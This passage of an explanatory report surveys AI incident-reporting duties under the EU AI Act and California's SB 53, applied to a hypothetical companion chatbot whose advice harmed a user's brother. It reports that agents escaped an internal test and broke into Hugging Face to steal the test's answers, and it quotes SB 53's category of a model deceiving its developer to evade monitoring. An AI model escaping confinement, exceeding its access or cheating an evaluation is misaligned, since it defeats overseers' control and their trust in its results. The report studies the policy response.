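The developer can decide whether to restrict C, but it may not have a choice about telling the authorities. Lawmakers have also had to choose a threshold. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that making rules too early may entrench policies that don't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose more evidence.

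These were the main reporting duties in early December 2026:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | High-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
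| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |

The EU's high-risk rules cover listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A companion app doesn't obviously fit either group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and set August 2028 for products. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman (2026). The start date for Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is less clear. The European Commission's draft guidance, which predates the amendment, gave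 August 2026, and Orrick lists no separate date. Since the article concerns high-risk systems, it probably has little effect until the other duties start.

The rules for general-purpose models are more likely to matter for C. They apply to companies that make the most capable models and cover incidents to which a model contributed directly or indirectly. If the developer's model is in that group, the brother's stay in hospital could count as serious harm to health, and a "possible" causal link might be enough to make a report prudent. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act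 Newsletter #115*).

SB 53 is much narrower. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
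- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

C's three reports fit none of these. Even if the brother had died, the developer would probably not have had to report it under SB 53, unless a court interpreted "loss of control" to include a chatbot giving terrible advice.

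A more dramatic incident also fell outside the law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state official told a hearing in August that this "did not meet the threshold". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in exactly the same way. They also object that a company often can't tell whether an incident qualifies until someone investigates it, even though reports are meant to get that information to the government. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the break-in was reportable in the EU, but that future ones may not be.

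Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations from November 18 to expand incident reporting and let California order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law.

The developer could report C's failures voluntarily, but it may worry about inviting a penalty. Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that reporting systems rarely work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because fear of fines discourages voluntary reports. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for industry workers. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for near misses in AI.

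The sister could also report the incident to California's emergency services office, Cal OES, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review hers. The law also requires the form to ask why the incident qualifies, and under the current definition she would struggle to give a reason.
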